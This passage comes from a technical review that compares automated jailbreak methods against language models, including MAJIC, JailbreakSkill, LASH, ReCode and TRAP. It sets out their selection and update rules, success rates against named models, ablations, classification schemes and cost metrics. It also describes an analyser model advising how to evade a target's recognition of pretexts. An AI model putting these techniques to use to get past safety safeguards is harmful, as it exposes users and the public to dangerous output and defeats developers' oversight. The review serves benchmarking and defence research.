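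new M_ij = M_ij + α [r + γ max_k(M_jk) − M_ij]

Here r is the reward for the latest result, α is a learning rate that shrinks over time, and γ sets the weight given to what can follow j. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and the largest probability in B's own row is 0.6, a failure that earns B no reward lowers the entry for B after A from 0.77 to 0.77 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.3 − 0.77), or about 0.72. The row no longer adds up to 1, so the program rescales it before the next draw. The program also occasionally moves the whole matrix partway back towards equal probabilities, which keeps every disguise in use.

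MAJIC's update rule is based on Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The term multiplied by γ estimates future reward in Q-learning, but in MAJIC it is a probability that measures how clearly one successor beats the others, not how often it succeeds. A disguise with five equally good successors therefore gets less credit than a disguise with one mediocre successor and four useless ones.

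On the 400 HarmBench behaviours, MAJIC beat all six other attacks on every target.

| Target | MAJIC: ASR | Best other attack: ASR | MAJIC: average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 55.2% (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.5% | 62.2% (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5% | 65.5% (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 84.7% (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 3.7% (ReNeLLM) | 29.5 |

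GPT-4o guided the search, but the HarmBench classifier scored these results, so MAJIC did not simply learn to satisfy its final judge. However, its average call counts look better than they should, because each failure by the other methods was evidently counted as 80 calls, while MAJIC's reported budgets go no higher than 40. The 80-call figure is inferred from an attack that never succeeded on Claude and averaged exactly 80 calls.

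### JailbreakSkill: choosing by category of risk

JailbreakSkill, from August 2026, starts with 16 modules that Wen and colleagues drew from published attacks. Five are fixed templates, and the other eleven are instructions that a small language model follows to rewrite the request. In the first stage, the controller works through the behaviours in order and tries at most ten modules on each, never the same one twice. It ranks the modules by

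score = z̄ + β √(ln N / n)

where z̄ is the module's average judge score on earlier behaviours in the same risk category, n is the number of times the controller has tried it in that category, N is the total number of attempts there, and β is 0.45. The second term is a bonus for modules with few attempts. GPTFuzzer selects templates by a similar rule, but JailbreakSkill keeps a separate record for each category.

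Suppose that the controller has made 25 attempts in one category, and that the judge scores replies from 1 to 5.

| Module | Attempts | Average judge score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 3.18 |
| B | 4 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

The controller tries B first, although A has the better average. If the target refuses B's prompt, B scores 1, which lowers its average to 2.44 and its total to about 2.80. The controller then tries A. Even if A also scores 1, it will rank above B on the next behaviour in this category.

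The controller tries modules with no record in a category before those that have one, so the first few behaviours in each category serve partly to test the library. If ten modules fail on the first behaviour, the controller starts the second with the six it has not yet tried.

With ten target calls per behaviour, this stage averaged 72.0% on AdvBench over eight targets, compared with 70.9% for TAP. On HarmBench it averaged 68.1%, compared with 54.6% for TAP. Although the AdvBench averages are close, the two methods differed widely on individual targets. JailbreakSkill led on the four open models and GPT-4.1, but trailed TAP on GPT-5.4 (13.9% to 19.6%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.4% to 73.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.9% to 66.5%).

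### How much a learned order adds

A modular attack may do well because its modules are good, with little help from the controller. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing the learned module order with random orders. They ran each of the 16 modules once on every behaviour, then used the stored results to calculate how random orders would have done. The learned order was better by 8.1 percentage points on AdvBench and 7.4 on HarmBench. It also used fewer calls, averaging 4.1 on AdvBench and 4.6 on HarmBench, against 6.0 and 6.2 for random orders.

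The same single runs show how much there was to gain. The table pools both test sets, weighting each by its number of behaviours.

| Modules used on each behaviour | Maximum target calls | Behaviours solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best single module for each target and test set, picked afterwards | 1 | 54.0% |
| Ten in random order | 10 | 62.5% |
| Ten in learned order | 10 | 70.3% |
| All 16 | 16 | 72.6% |

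If these runs are comparable, ten modules in random order fall about ten points short of the full library, and the learned order recovers nearly eight of those points. So the controller was close to the best any ordering of these modules could do.

Much of the gain came from one target, MAGIC-14B, an open model trained against an automated attacker. On this model, the learned order led by 24.3 points on AdvBench and 16.5 on HarmBench. It needed only 1.5 calls per behaviour on AdvBench, which suggests that one or two modules worked on almost every behaviour and that the controller soon found them. Without MAGIC-14B, the average gain was about six points on each test set. The gain was positive on every target, so the effect doesn't depend on MAGIC-14B alone.

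The gap between 54.0% and 72.6% is weaker evidence that the modules complement one another, because the best single module had one attempt and the full library had 16. The rewriting model and the targets both sampled at random, so repeating the best module 16 times would also have solved more behaviours than running it once. Still, the modules clearly differ in where they work. The module with the highest average, 42.1%, never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AdvBench.

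*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) gives another reason to keep learning during the attack. It applies bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, to a set of known jailbreaks. A simpler method is to try every jailbreak on a small sample of requests and then use only the best one. With one unlucky ordering of the requests, that method chose a jailbreak that succeeded on 5.1% of the evaluation requests. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that chooses each option about as often as it is likely to be the best, reached 67.2% with the same ordering. Because this comparison uses a single unlucky ordering, it doesn't show how often a small sample leads to such a poor choice.

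In MAJIC, order made a much larger difference. On GPT-4o, the full method beat random choices by about 30 points, while a fixed sequence, at 68.5%, did little better than random. The full method needed 13.1 calls on average, compared with 31.6 for the fixed sequence and 33.4 for random choices. Order probably matters more here because MAJIC applies each disguise to a prompt that already carries the previous ones, so a different order produces a different prompt, whereas a JailbreakSkill module always starts from the original request. If MAJIC did the same, order should mainly affect how soon the attack succeeds, since even a random order tries each of the five disguises many times over dozens of calls.

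The pool of methods matters about as much as the controller, since MAJIC beat TAP by 30 points on GPT-4o even when it chose methods at random. But AutoDAN-Turbo, at 84.7%, did better than this random version of MAJIC.

### LASH: blending the outputs of several attacks

LASH, from May 2026, uses whole attacks as its modules. For each behaviour, it first runs short versions of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, with at most 5, 5 and 10 target calls. Each of them supplies one prompt, called a seed. LASH then gives every seed a number z and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function:

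w_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the three numbers are 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A composition model (GPT-4o-mini in the main tests) receives the behaviour, the seeds and the weights, and writes a single prompt meant to draw on each seed in proportion to its weight.

The program searches for good weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best members of a population and makes altered copies of them:

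1. Start with all three seeds and draw eight random sets of numbers.
2. Turn each set into a prompt, send it to the target and have a judge model score the reply from 0 to 10. A reply that contains a refusal phrase scores 0 without a call to the judge.
3. Keep the highest-scoring sets and refill the population by adding random noise to them. Do this twice.
4. If nothing has succeeded, repeat the process with smaller groups of seeds.

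Three seeds form seven possible groups. If two sets are kept after each round, one group takes 8 + 6 + 6 = 20 calls, and all seven take 140. The seeds take another 20, which brings the total to 160, the limit that Nafi and colleagues set for every search method. Dropping seeds is useful because a bad one can make the combination worse.

LASH scored 74.5% on average with a mean of 30 target calls, including those used for seeds, while TAP scored 40.7% with 55. LASH scored between 79% and 89% on five of the targets and 31% on GPT-5.4-nano. It had the highest score on every target except Gemini 2.0 Flash, where a fixed text transformation that does no searching beat it by two points.

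To test whether blending helps, Nafi and colleagues counted how often at least one seed worked on its own. This happened for 49% of behaviours on Llama-2-7B and 65% on Vicuna-7B, compared with 80% and 83% for LASH. They describe these as the largest gains, so blending added at most about 20 points on average. The rest of LASH's 34-point lead over TAP comes from running three short attacks and accepting a success from any of them.

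The Llama-2 figure also casts doubt on the baselines. With up to 160 calls, PAIR succeeded on 1% of behaviours there, TAP on 31% and AutoDAN-Turbo on 7%. Even with no overlap, that totals 39%, compared with 49% for the seeds, which used at most 20 calls in total. Longer runs of the same attacks should not do worse, so either the baselines ran with poor settings or the seeds differed in some other way. The 34-point lead therefore probably overstates LASH's advantage.

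It is also unclear how much the weights matter. On GPT-4o-mini, replacing the searched weights with equal ones cut the ASR from 85% to 24%. But equal weights allow only seven different inputs to the composition model, one for each group of seeds, while the full search can try up to 140, so some of the gain may come from more attempts. If the seeds used most of their 20 calls, the average search used only about ten on blends, and the first eight of those have random weights. Comparing the full search with one that draws all its weights at random, using the same number of calls, would show whether selecting the weights helps.

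Nafi and colleagues also examined Llama-2's internal states on behaviours where every seed failed but the blend succeeded. When they copied states from the successful run into a failed one, the model's later states came to resemble those of typical successful attacks. This suggests that a blend is more than a reworded seed. However, they measured the resemblance with a classifier trained on internal states and did not check whether the model then complied.

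### JailbreakSkill's second stage: revising the modules

A controller that only chooses can't get further than its library allows. JailbreakSkill's second stage writes new modules for the behaviours that the first stage failed to solve:

1. Group the unsolved behaviours by risk category and try any new modules that already exist for other categories.
2. Have an analyser model read a sample of the failed attempts and decide what went wrong. The target may have recognised the harmful request, the rewriting may have changed its meaning, or the prompt may have given too little context.
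3. Have a second component revise an existing module, combine two of them or invent a new one.
4. Test the result on the unsolved behaviours and keep it if it solves at least one.

The test in step 4 is easy to pass when many behaviours remain. After the first stage, 123 behaviours in one category remained unsolved against GPT-5.4. A new module with only a 1% chance of success on each would have a 71% chance of solving at least one.

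The analyser also contributed in that category. After sixteen new modules, most of them variations on the same cover story, had failed to resolve the category, the analyser concluded that the target now recognised the story as a pretext and recommended changing the prompt's format instead. The first module in the new format got a partial answer to one behaviour where the previous module had got only refusals.

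Wen and colleagues ran the second stage on five targets, allowing up to 20 further calls per behaviour. Averaged over both test sets, JailbreakSkill reached 71.1% at 30 calls, compared with 63.1% for TAP. On AdvBench the two were about level, with JailbreakSkill at 74.2% and TAP at 75.1%, although the replies JailbreakSkill elicited scored higher on the StrongREJECT rubric (0.86 versus 0.77).

These figures combine the effects of new modules and 20 more calls. The other methods got the same extra calls without revising anything, so their gains roughly indicate how much extra calls alone can achieve.

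| Method | AdvBench, 10 calls | AdvBench, 30 calls | HarmBench, 10 calls | HarmBench, 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 45.7% | 63.5% |
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |

JailbreakSkill gained 17.5 points on AdvBench, only slightly more than ReNeLLM, and ReNeLLM gained more on HarmBench. On average, revising the modules did little better than continuing an ordinary attack. But JailbreakSkill could not have continued for long without new modules, because it began with 16 and uses each only once per behaviour.

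GPT-5.4 is the exception. The second stage raised the ASR on AdvBench from 13.9% to 62.5% for this model, a gain of nearly 49 points, while the extra calls raised TAP's ASR by only 9 points and PAIR's by 16. Excluding GPT-5.4, TAP led JailbreakSkill on AdvBench by about 87% to 77%. Revision seems most valuable when nearly everything in the original library fails. It helped less on Claude Sonnet 4.6, another resistant target, where the ASR rose only from 41.9% to 51.4%. Some of the new modules also worked on other requests and models.

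### When an extra component hurts

An attack can combine several components without learning which ones work. ReNeLLM, from 2024, first has an attacker model rewrite the request. A filter then checks whether the rewritten request still looks harmful on its own, and sends it back for another rewrite if it doesn't. Once a request passes, ReNeLLM places it in a ready-made scenario.

ReNeLLM was the strongest of the 11 attacks that He and colleagues compared in August 2026. On HarmBench it averaged a 98.7% success rate across five target models, with 3.9 target calls per behaviour. Those figures depend on a lenient setting, in which Llama Guard 4 was the judge and most of the targets were older models. In a second test, with GPT-4o as the judge and 20 calls, ReNeLLM's success rate was 31% on GPT-5, 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

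He and colleagues then built their own composed attack, ReCode, which drops ReNeLLM's filter. Each attempt rewrites the request once in a randomly chosen style, makes random changes to its characters, as Best-of-N does, and wraps the result in a randomly chosen code template. They removed one component at a time and measured the ASR on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours.

| Version | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
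|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 96% | 98% | 85% | 80% | 46% | 81.0% |
| No rewriting | 72% | 43% | 5% | 12% | 4% | 27.2% |
| No character changes | 95% | 95% | 63% | 77% | 38% | 73.6% |
| No code wrapping | 83% | 66% | 49% | 70% | 57% | 65.0% |

Rewriting looks by far the most important, but the version without it had only five fixed prompts to try, so it couldn't use all 20 calls. The code wrapping helped on four targets and hurt on the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, where removing it raised the ASR from 46% to 57%.

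With 100 behaviours, an 11-point difference could be chance, but the provider's interface records make a real effect more likely. The interface marked 40.4% of the full attack's calls as filtered, compared with 15.1% when the code wrapping was removed, with more than a thousand calls in each case. He and colleagues hypothesise that Claude is especially sensitive to this recognisable structure. They did not test a version with both the code wrapping and the character changes removed.

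The best argument for a controller is that no fixed combination was best on every target. But the gain might be small. A controller that always picked the best combination in the table for each target would have averaged 83.2%, about two points more than using every component on every target. Choosing separately for each behaviour could gain more, but these averages don't show how much.

### Whether stronger auxiliary models explain the gains

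Modular attacks often use additional language models to write, blend or revise prompts. If those models are stronger than the ones available to the baselines, the comparison partly measures the difference in model strength.

This is not a serious problem for JailbreakSkill's first stage. Wen and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker in every method that needed one, and ranking the modules requires no model. JailbreakSkill made 3.1 rewriting calls per behaviour, less than a tenth of TAP's auxiliary calls.

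Giving every method the same weak attacker model may still favour JailbreakSkill, whose advantage might shrink with a stronger one. Its five fixed templates work equally well with any attacker model, while TAP relies on that model for every prompt. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a weaker attacker cut TAP's success rate by more than half.

The second stage is harder to judge because it uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to diagnose failures and write new modules, and no baseline had a model that strong. Wen and colleagues did not give Claude to the baselines because it might refuse to write jailbreak prompts directly. They report that the analysis and the writing each took only 0.23 calls per behaviour, but Claude's help could still be important because a module it writes once can serve dozens of behaviours. Running the second stage with Qwen2.5-7B instead of Claude would show how much of the jump on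 GPT-5.4 depends on the stronger model.

MAJIC's results don't depend on a strong attacker model, because it used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. For LASH, Nafi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the open model Qwen2.5-14B as the composition model. The average ASR over five targets barely changed, from 73.6% to 72.0%. Qwen was better by four or five points on each of the three open targets, but worse by six on GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-5.4-nano, the hardest target, the ASR fell from 31% to 16%, which is below the 24% that TAP, one of LASH's own modules, had reached there.

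## Hard cases and rival classifications

Most published attacks clearly fit one of the four families. Where the others belong depends on how "candidate", "module" and "reuse" are defined, and changing one of these definitions can move a whole group of methods from one family to another.

### AutoDAN-Turbo: one chain and a library

AutoDAN-Turbo is a cross-behaviour attack because of its strategy library. Without the library, it would be linear refinement, since it develops one prompt at a time within a single behaviour.

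Its stored strategies are not modules, because a module must be able to produce an attack on its own, and a stored strategy is only a description until the attacker model turns it into a prompt. One could otherwise call the method modular, since a rule picks which strategies the attacker model receives.

A method is harder to classify when the tester uses a finished library and never updates it. Changing the order of the behaviours would then make no difference beyond chance, as with templates written in advance. But the library was built from the results of attacks on other behaviours. The simplest rule is to treat building the library as part of the method, which keeps a frozen library in the cross-behaviour family.

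### Best-of-N: a search that ignores the replies

Best-of-N varies a request without using the replies, so each attempt is a stream of length one with an empty history. This technically meets the definition of linear refinement, although no attempt refines an earlier one.

Best-of-N is best treated as the limiting case of linear refinement. A separate family for unguided sampling would describe it better, but PAIR with its depth set to one would then have to move into that family, although only a setting had changed.

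Xu and colleagues record Best-of-N as an attack that needs iterative feedback from the target. This can be reconciled with the account given here, because the program needs a verdict on each reply to know when to stop, although it does not use that feedback to guide later attempts.

### TRAP: a tree of strategies

TRAP, from October 2026, has the name most likely to mislead, because its tree is a taxonomy that sorts the 164 strategies into 11 families, such as social engineering and role-play. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh built the tree before any testing, from jailbreaks that had already worked. They used GPT and Claude models to generate suggested labels and groupings, which they then reviewed.

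For each attempt, the program moves from the root to one strategy, usually by choosing a family, a subtype, a group of tactics and then the strategy itself. Each strategy has its own pool of templates, and the program inserts the behaviour into one of them. It may then add wording from a similar prompt that succeeded before.

Every branching point stores a number H for each of its options, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities π. One time in ten, the program ignores them and picks an option at random. After the judge has scored the reply, the program updates the numbers at each point along the path:

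chosen option: H ← H + α (R − b)(1 − π)

every other option: H ← H − α (R − b) π

R is the reward, b is a running average of past rewards, and α is 0.1. The last choice on the path gets the full reward, and each earlier choice gets 85% of what the next one gets. A family therefore gains less from a success than the specific strategy does.

Suppose that all 11 families start with an equal probability of 9.1%, that b is 0, and that a strategy earns a reward of 2 after four choices. The family's share of the reward is 2 × 0.85³, or about 1.23. Its number rises by 0.11 and each of the others falls by 0.01, which raises its probability to about 10.2%. One success changes little, but the program stores past results and learns from them repeatedly.

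TRAP keeps these numbers between behaviours, which meets the cross-behaviour condition. It is also modular, because each strategy has templates that can produce a prompt and a controller chooses among them. It isn't a tree search, because it keeps only one candidate at a time. Its controller is unusual because it doesn't take the behaviour as input. Unlike JailbreakSkill's controller, it learns only what works on a target in general.

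### TRAP's results

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ran TRAP on all 520 AdvBench behaviours, with at most ten calls to the target model per behaviour. The AutoDAN in this table is an older attack that evolves a population of prompts, not AutoDAN-Turbo.

| Target | TRAP: ASR | Best of four other attacks: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.9% | 25.8% (AutoDAN) |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 42.1% (AutoDAN) |
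| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 7.3% (TAP) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 9.6% (AutoDAN) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 13.3% (TAP) |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.6% | 24.2% (AutoDAN) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |

The size of TRAP's lead is doubtful because the other attacks ran with their original settings, not with the same number of calls. PAIR reached 5.4% on Mistral-7B, whereas Maple, Kumar and Tapwal got 17% to 24% on that model from a single PAIR call, though with different behaviours and a different judge. The zeros for gpt-oss-120b don't show that the model is robust, because ReCode, the composed attack from He and colleagues, reached 98% on it.

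The judge is another problem. The same evaluator steered TRAP and scored every method, and its input includes the attack prompt as well as the reply. On a shared set of replies, it classified 32.5% as jailbreaks, compared with 45.8% by majority vote of three human annotators. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh rescored the results for two targets with nine automated judges, no attack ranked first under all nine.

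The tree structure seems to contribute little. On 52 behaviours, the researchers compared a tree of 36 strategies with a flat list of the same 36. The tree solved one more behaviour on each of four targets, four more on Qwen3-235B and two fewer on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average gain was about two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

TRAP gained more from borrowed prompts than from its own. Its starting memory held successful prompts from other attack methods, public collections and manual work. Across the six targets on which TRAP ever succeeded, the average attack success rate was 75.0% without this memory and 83.7% with it. When TRAP also added its own successes during the run, the average was only 77.9%, so there is no sign that storing its own prompts helped. It is unknown whether carrying its preferences between behaviours helped, because the ablations varied the tree and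 the memory but never reset the preferences.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Some researchers train the attacker model itself. The attacker writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The weights then serve the same purpose as a strategy library, but nobody can read or delete individual strategies in them.

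A method that fine-tunes an attacker on the results of attacks on other behaviours is cross-behaviour, by the same rule that applies to frozen libraries. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that the fine-tuning takes a long time but that the attacker then produces prompts quickly. A tester who saw only this quick phase might class the method as linear refinement, since the attacker may write a single prompt per behaviour and keep nothing.

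Only training on the outcomes of attack attempts should count as reuse under that rule, because every language model has learned something about jailbreaks from its training text. When Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned attacker models to stop them refusing and then ran PAIR, the method was still linear refinement. MasterKey is harder to classify. It fine-tunes a model on jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, so it is cross-behaviour if other people's attempts count.

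The use of reinforcement learning does not by itself determine which family an attack belongs to. TRAP also uses it, but to train a controller, and an attack with a trained controller is classified as modular.

### Conversations as candidates

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker leads the target towards the harmful request over several messages. The early messages may be harmless and aren't meant to fulfil the behaviour, so it makes more sense to count the whole conversation as one candidate than to count each early message as a failed one. Five conversations of four turns each are then five candidates but 20 target calls.

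With that change, the four questions work as before. A program that restarts the conversation after each failure, using information from the failed attempt, is doing linear refinement. If it tries several continuations from the same point and keeps the best, it is doing tree search. If it reuses a successful plan on another request, it is a cross-behaviour attack. A method in any family can be multi-turn, so multi-turn methods are not a fifth family.

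The one real difference between conversational attacks and single-prompt attacks such as PAIR is that the target's context includes its own previous replies. A refusal in the second turn may therefore make a refusal in the third more likely, so the restart formula can hold between conversations but not between turns within one.

TRAP is again misleading here because twelve of its strategies belong to a family named "multi-turn manipulation", but the program sends each of them as a single message.

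### Four other ways to sort attacks

Xu and colleagues, whose survey appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, sort attacks into seven types by what they call the dominant mechanism:

- logprob-based attacks use token probabilities, gradients or similar signals
- shuffle-based attacks make small changes to the surface of the text
- LLM-based attacks have another language model write or refine the prompts
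- multi-round attacks spread the request over a conversation
- flaw-based attacks exploit a weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages
- strategy-based attacks rely on manipulative ideas that people designed
- template-based attacks vary a set of complete, ready-made prompts

The classification is meant to give an overview of the field and to help choose representative attacks for a benchmark, but its types are based on different criteria. "LLM-based" refers to a tool, "multi-round" to a format and "template-based" to a starting point. An attack can easily fit two types, and deciding which mechanism is dominant then requires judgement.

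*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks by how they produce the prompt. Human-based attacks use prompts that people wrote. Obfuscation-based attacks encode, translate or disguise the request, and heuristic-based attacks vary existing jailbreaks by mutation or random search. Feedback-based attacks revise the prompt in response to a score or gradient, while fine-tuning-based attacks train an attacker model. Attacks in the remaining category change the target's sampling settings but not the request. Because the researchers count a gradient as feedback, they put GCG, which needs access to the weights, in the same category as PAIR and TAP.

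This classification was meant to show what similar attacks have in common when they meet defences, but the boundary between heuristic-based and feedback-based attacks is not sharp. GPTFuzzer is classed as heuristic-based even though it uses past success to choose which template to mutate, because that feedback does not affect the mutation itself.

The LASH paper has the loosest scheme. Nafi and colleagues describe four "overlapping subfamilies": refinement loops run by an attacker model, methods that mutate templates or draw on a strategy library, transformations of the request, and trained generators. They use the grouping to argue that each existing method is confined to one kind of search, so combining methods should help. Elsewhere, they list a refinement loop and a tree search as examples of different families, although their scheme puts PAIR, a refinement loop, and TAP, a tree search,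 in the same subfamily.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts prompts instead of programs. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, published the scheme in February, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used it for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October. It has four families:

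- perturbation changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning
- encoding abuse hides the request in a code or format
- overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a part
- composition and ordering arranges pieces of text so that the whole gets past the safeguards

Below these are eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each prompt must go under exactly one mechanism, so that different organisations label it the same way and an auditor can check what a benchmark covers. The scheme leaves out multi-turn attacks because they depend on the state of the conversation and on how the attacker adapts, which makes them hard to label and to test under controlled conditions.

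### Where the schemes disagree

| What the scheme sorts by | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the search keeps | linear refinement | tree search | cross-behaviour | cross-behaviour |
| Dominant mechanism, seven types | LLM-based | LLM-based | template-based | LLM-based |
| How the attack produces the prompt, six categories | feedback-based | feedback-based | heuristic-based | not covered |
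| Kind of search, four subfamilies | refinement loop | refinement loop | mutation and strategy | mutation and strategy |
| What the prompt does (MLCommons) | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

Only the fourfold ordering separates PAIR from TAP. This is useful for studying branching and pruning, but grouping the two methods together, as the other schemes do, is also reasonable because changing two settings turns TAP into PAIR.

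AutoDAN-Turbo is classified less consistently than the other methods. Xu and colleagues group it with PAIR and TAP because a language model writes its prompts. Nafi and colleagues group it with GPTFuzzer because it draws on stored material. Under JailbreakRadar's definitions it would probably be feedback-based, since it revises its approach after each reply and starts without human-written jailbreaks.

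The schemes also classify trained attackers differently. JailbreakRadar and the LASH paper give them their own category, while Xu and colleagues include at least one, Auto-RT, among the LLM-based attacks.

The MLCommons row has no fixed entries because the benchmark does not disclose which attacks it uses, and because a search program can write many kinds of prompt. The February paper is unclear about where PAIR's prompts belong. In one place, it lists automated search procedures that refine a prompt's structure under composition and ordering, which could put everything PAIR writes in that family. In another, it states that only a prompt's observable properties should count, which would put a role-play prompt from PAIR under overt carriers. Although the paper's scheme is designed around mechanisms, it also divides perturbations by how they were found, separating one prompt edited by hand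 from an automated search for changes that work widely. Nobody could reliably tell from the prompt alone which of these produced it.

### Sorting by search or by what the prompt does

One argument for sorting by mechanism is that a target model receives only a prompt. If PAIR and a human tester write the same role-play scenario, the model will treat both the same way. Developers also train models on prompts and build filters to catch them, so they need to know which kinds get through.

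Knowing an attack's search family doesn't help a developer decide what to fix, because one program can produce prompts that use almost any mechanism. TRAP is the clearest example, with strategies that range from encoding to emotional pressure. Which strategies work also depends on the target. Of TRAP's eight most-used strategy families, obfuscation ranked first on DeepSeek-V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer can see from the overall success rate of 78% on Gemini that something is wrong, but can't identify the weakness from that figure alone.

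A tester could run one attack from each of the four search families and still explore only one weakness, because all four attacks might end up using role-play. The test would then look broader than it was. Maple and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that collect well-known jailbreaks, where popular styles crowd out the rest.

Given the MLCommons results, a developer using this approach could reasonably start with role-play attacks. Averaged over eight open-weight models, 35.7% of replies to role-play and template attacks were unsafe, compared with 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and both kinds of perturbation.

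These numbers are rough. In calibration, the automated evaluator wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies. It must have done so less often in the benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65% of replies to attacks, but its true error rate there is unknown and may differ between mechanisms. Maple and colleagues also point out that a low flag rate for encoded requests may mean that some models didn't understand them.

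The best argument for classifying these methods by how they search is that a real attacker adapts. The MLCommons benchmark generates its prompts in advance and doesn't revise them in response to the tested model. Its 35.7% is the share of unsafe replies to fixed prompts, which is weak evidence of how often someone would succeed if they could try again 50 times and learn from each refusal. How quickly success grows with more attempts, and whether a success on one request helps with the next, are properties of the search that can't be measured from a single prompt.

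Sorting by mechanism also works badly for attacks that combine several, such as ReCode and LASH. The MLCommons scheme sets aside prompts in which no single mechanism clearly dominates, so it risks excluding some of the most effective prompts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) instead lets one attack carry several labels. Its scheme has seven families of mechanism and was used to annotate 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model. This is more faithful to how people attack models, but an attack with several labels counts towards the success rate of each mechanism, so the rates no longer describe separate groups of attacks.

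Mechanism labels are also partly subjective. MLCommons classifies Base64, a standard way of encoding text, as encoding abuse. TRAP's tree puts it in a general "jailbreak techniques" family, even though it has a separate family for obfuscation.

Some evidence suggests that defenders should care how an attack was made. Chu and colleagues found that attacks built from existing jailbreaks often had high success rates but produced similar prompts, which made them easy to filter out. PAIR and TAP produced more varied prompts, and filtering reduced their success less. Variety is a property of a whole run, so labelling each prompt separately would miss it.

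Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear that search families classify programs and mechanisms classify prompts. The search family is the better basis for comparing effort, reach and reuse, because those are properties of programs. But a developer also needs to know which mechanisms succeeded in order to make a repair, so testers should break down the successes by mechanism as well. In PAIR's original results on Vicuna-13B, for example, each success took about ten target calls, which indicates the effort involved, and role-play dominated the successes, so a developer would begin there.

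## What an attack costs, and how to count it

An attack's success rate means little without knowing how much effort the attack took. Yet 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Among researchers who do measure effort, some count calls to the target model and others count computation, and the choice can change which attack appears to take the least effort.

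### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | What to count | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | every reply from the target model | rate limits, warnings and account suspension |
| Attacker calls | every use of the model that writes candidates | the attacker's own hardware or budget |
| Judge calls | every use of a model to score replies or filter candidates | the same, though a person can judge a short run |
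| Computation | arithmetic operations in all the models | model size and length of text |
| Money | the price of tokens or rented hardware | the provider's prices |
| Warm-up | any of the above, before the behaviours under test | how many behaviours share it |

Adding all six together would count some work twice, because computation and money measure the same calls in different units, and warm-up includes any kind of work a method does in advance.

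Methods differ greatly in which models they call and when. Best-of-N, for example, calls a judge but no attacker model, while JCB uses an attacker model only before the run starts.

He and colleagues count each reply that the target generates independently as one target call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies during warm-up. If one request to a provider's interface returns ten sampled replies, they count ten calls.

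### ASR@B and average target calls

To write ASR@B as a formula, let s_i(B) be 1 if the judge records a success on behaviour i within B target calls, and 0 otherwise. For n behaviours,

ASR@B = (1/n) × Σ s_i(B)

Average target calls (ATC) measures how soon the successes come. Let c_i(B) be the number of the call on which behaviour i first succeeds, or B if it never does. Then

ATC_B = (1/n) × Σ c_i(B)

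Suppose an attack is run on four behaviours, with a limit of 10 calls for each. It succeeds on three of them, at calls 1, 3 and 8, and fails on the fourth. ASR@5 is 50% and ASR@10 is 75%. ATC is (1 + 3 + 8 + 10) / 4 = 5.5. The average over the successes alone is 4, while dividing all 22 calls by the three successes gives 7.3. Chao and colleagues reported the success-only average for PAIR, and Mehrotra and colleagues included failures in the average for TAP, so "average queries" can mean different things in different papers.

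ATC also depends on the limit. With a limit of 100, the same three successes and one failure would give an ATC of 28. The reason is easier to see from an equivalent formula:

ATC_B = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed from b = 0 to B − 1

An attack makes call b + 1 on a behaviour only if the first b calls have all failed, so every extra call on an unsolved behaviour raises the average number of calls.

### Eleven attacks with 100 target calls each

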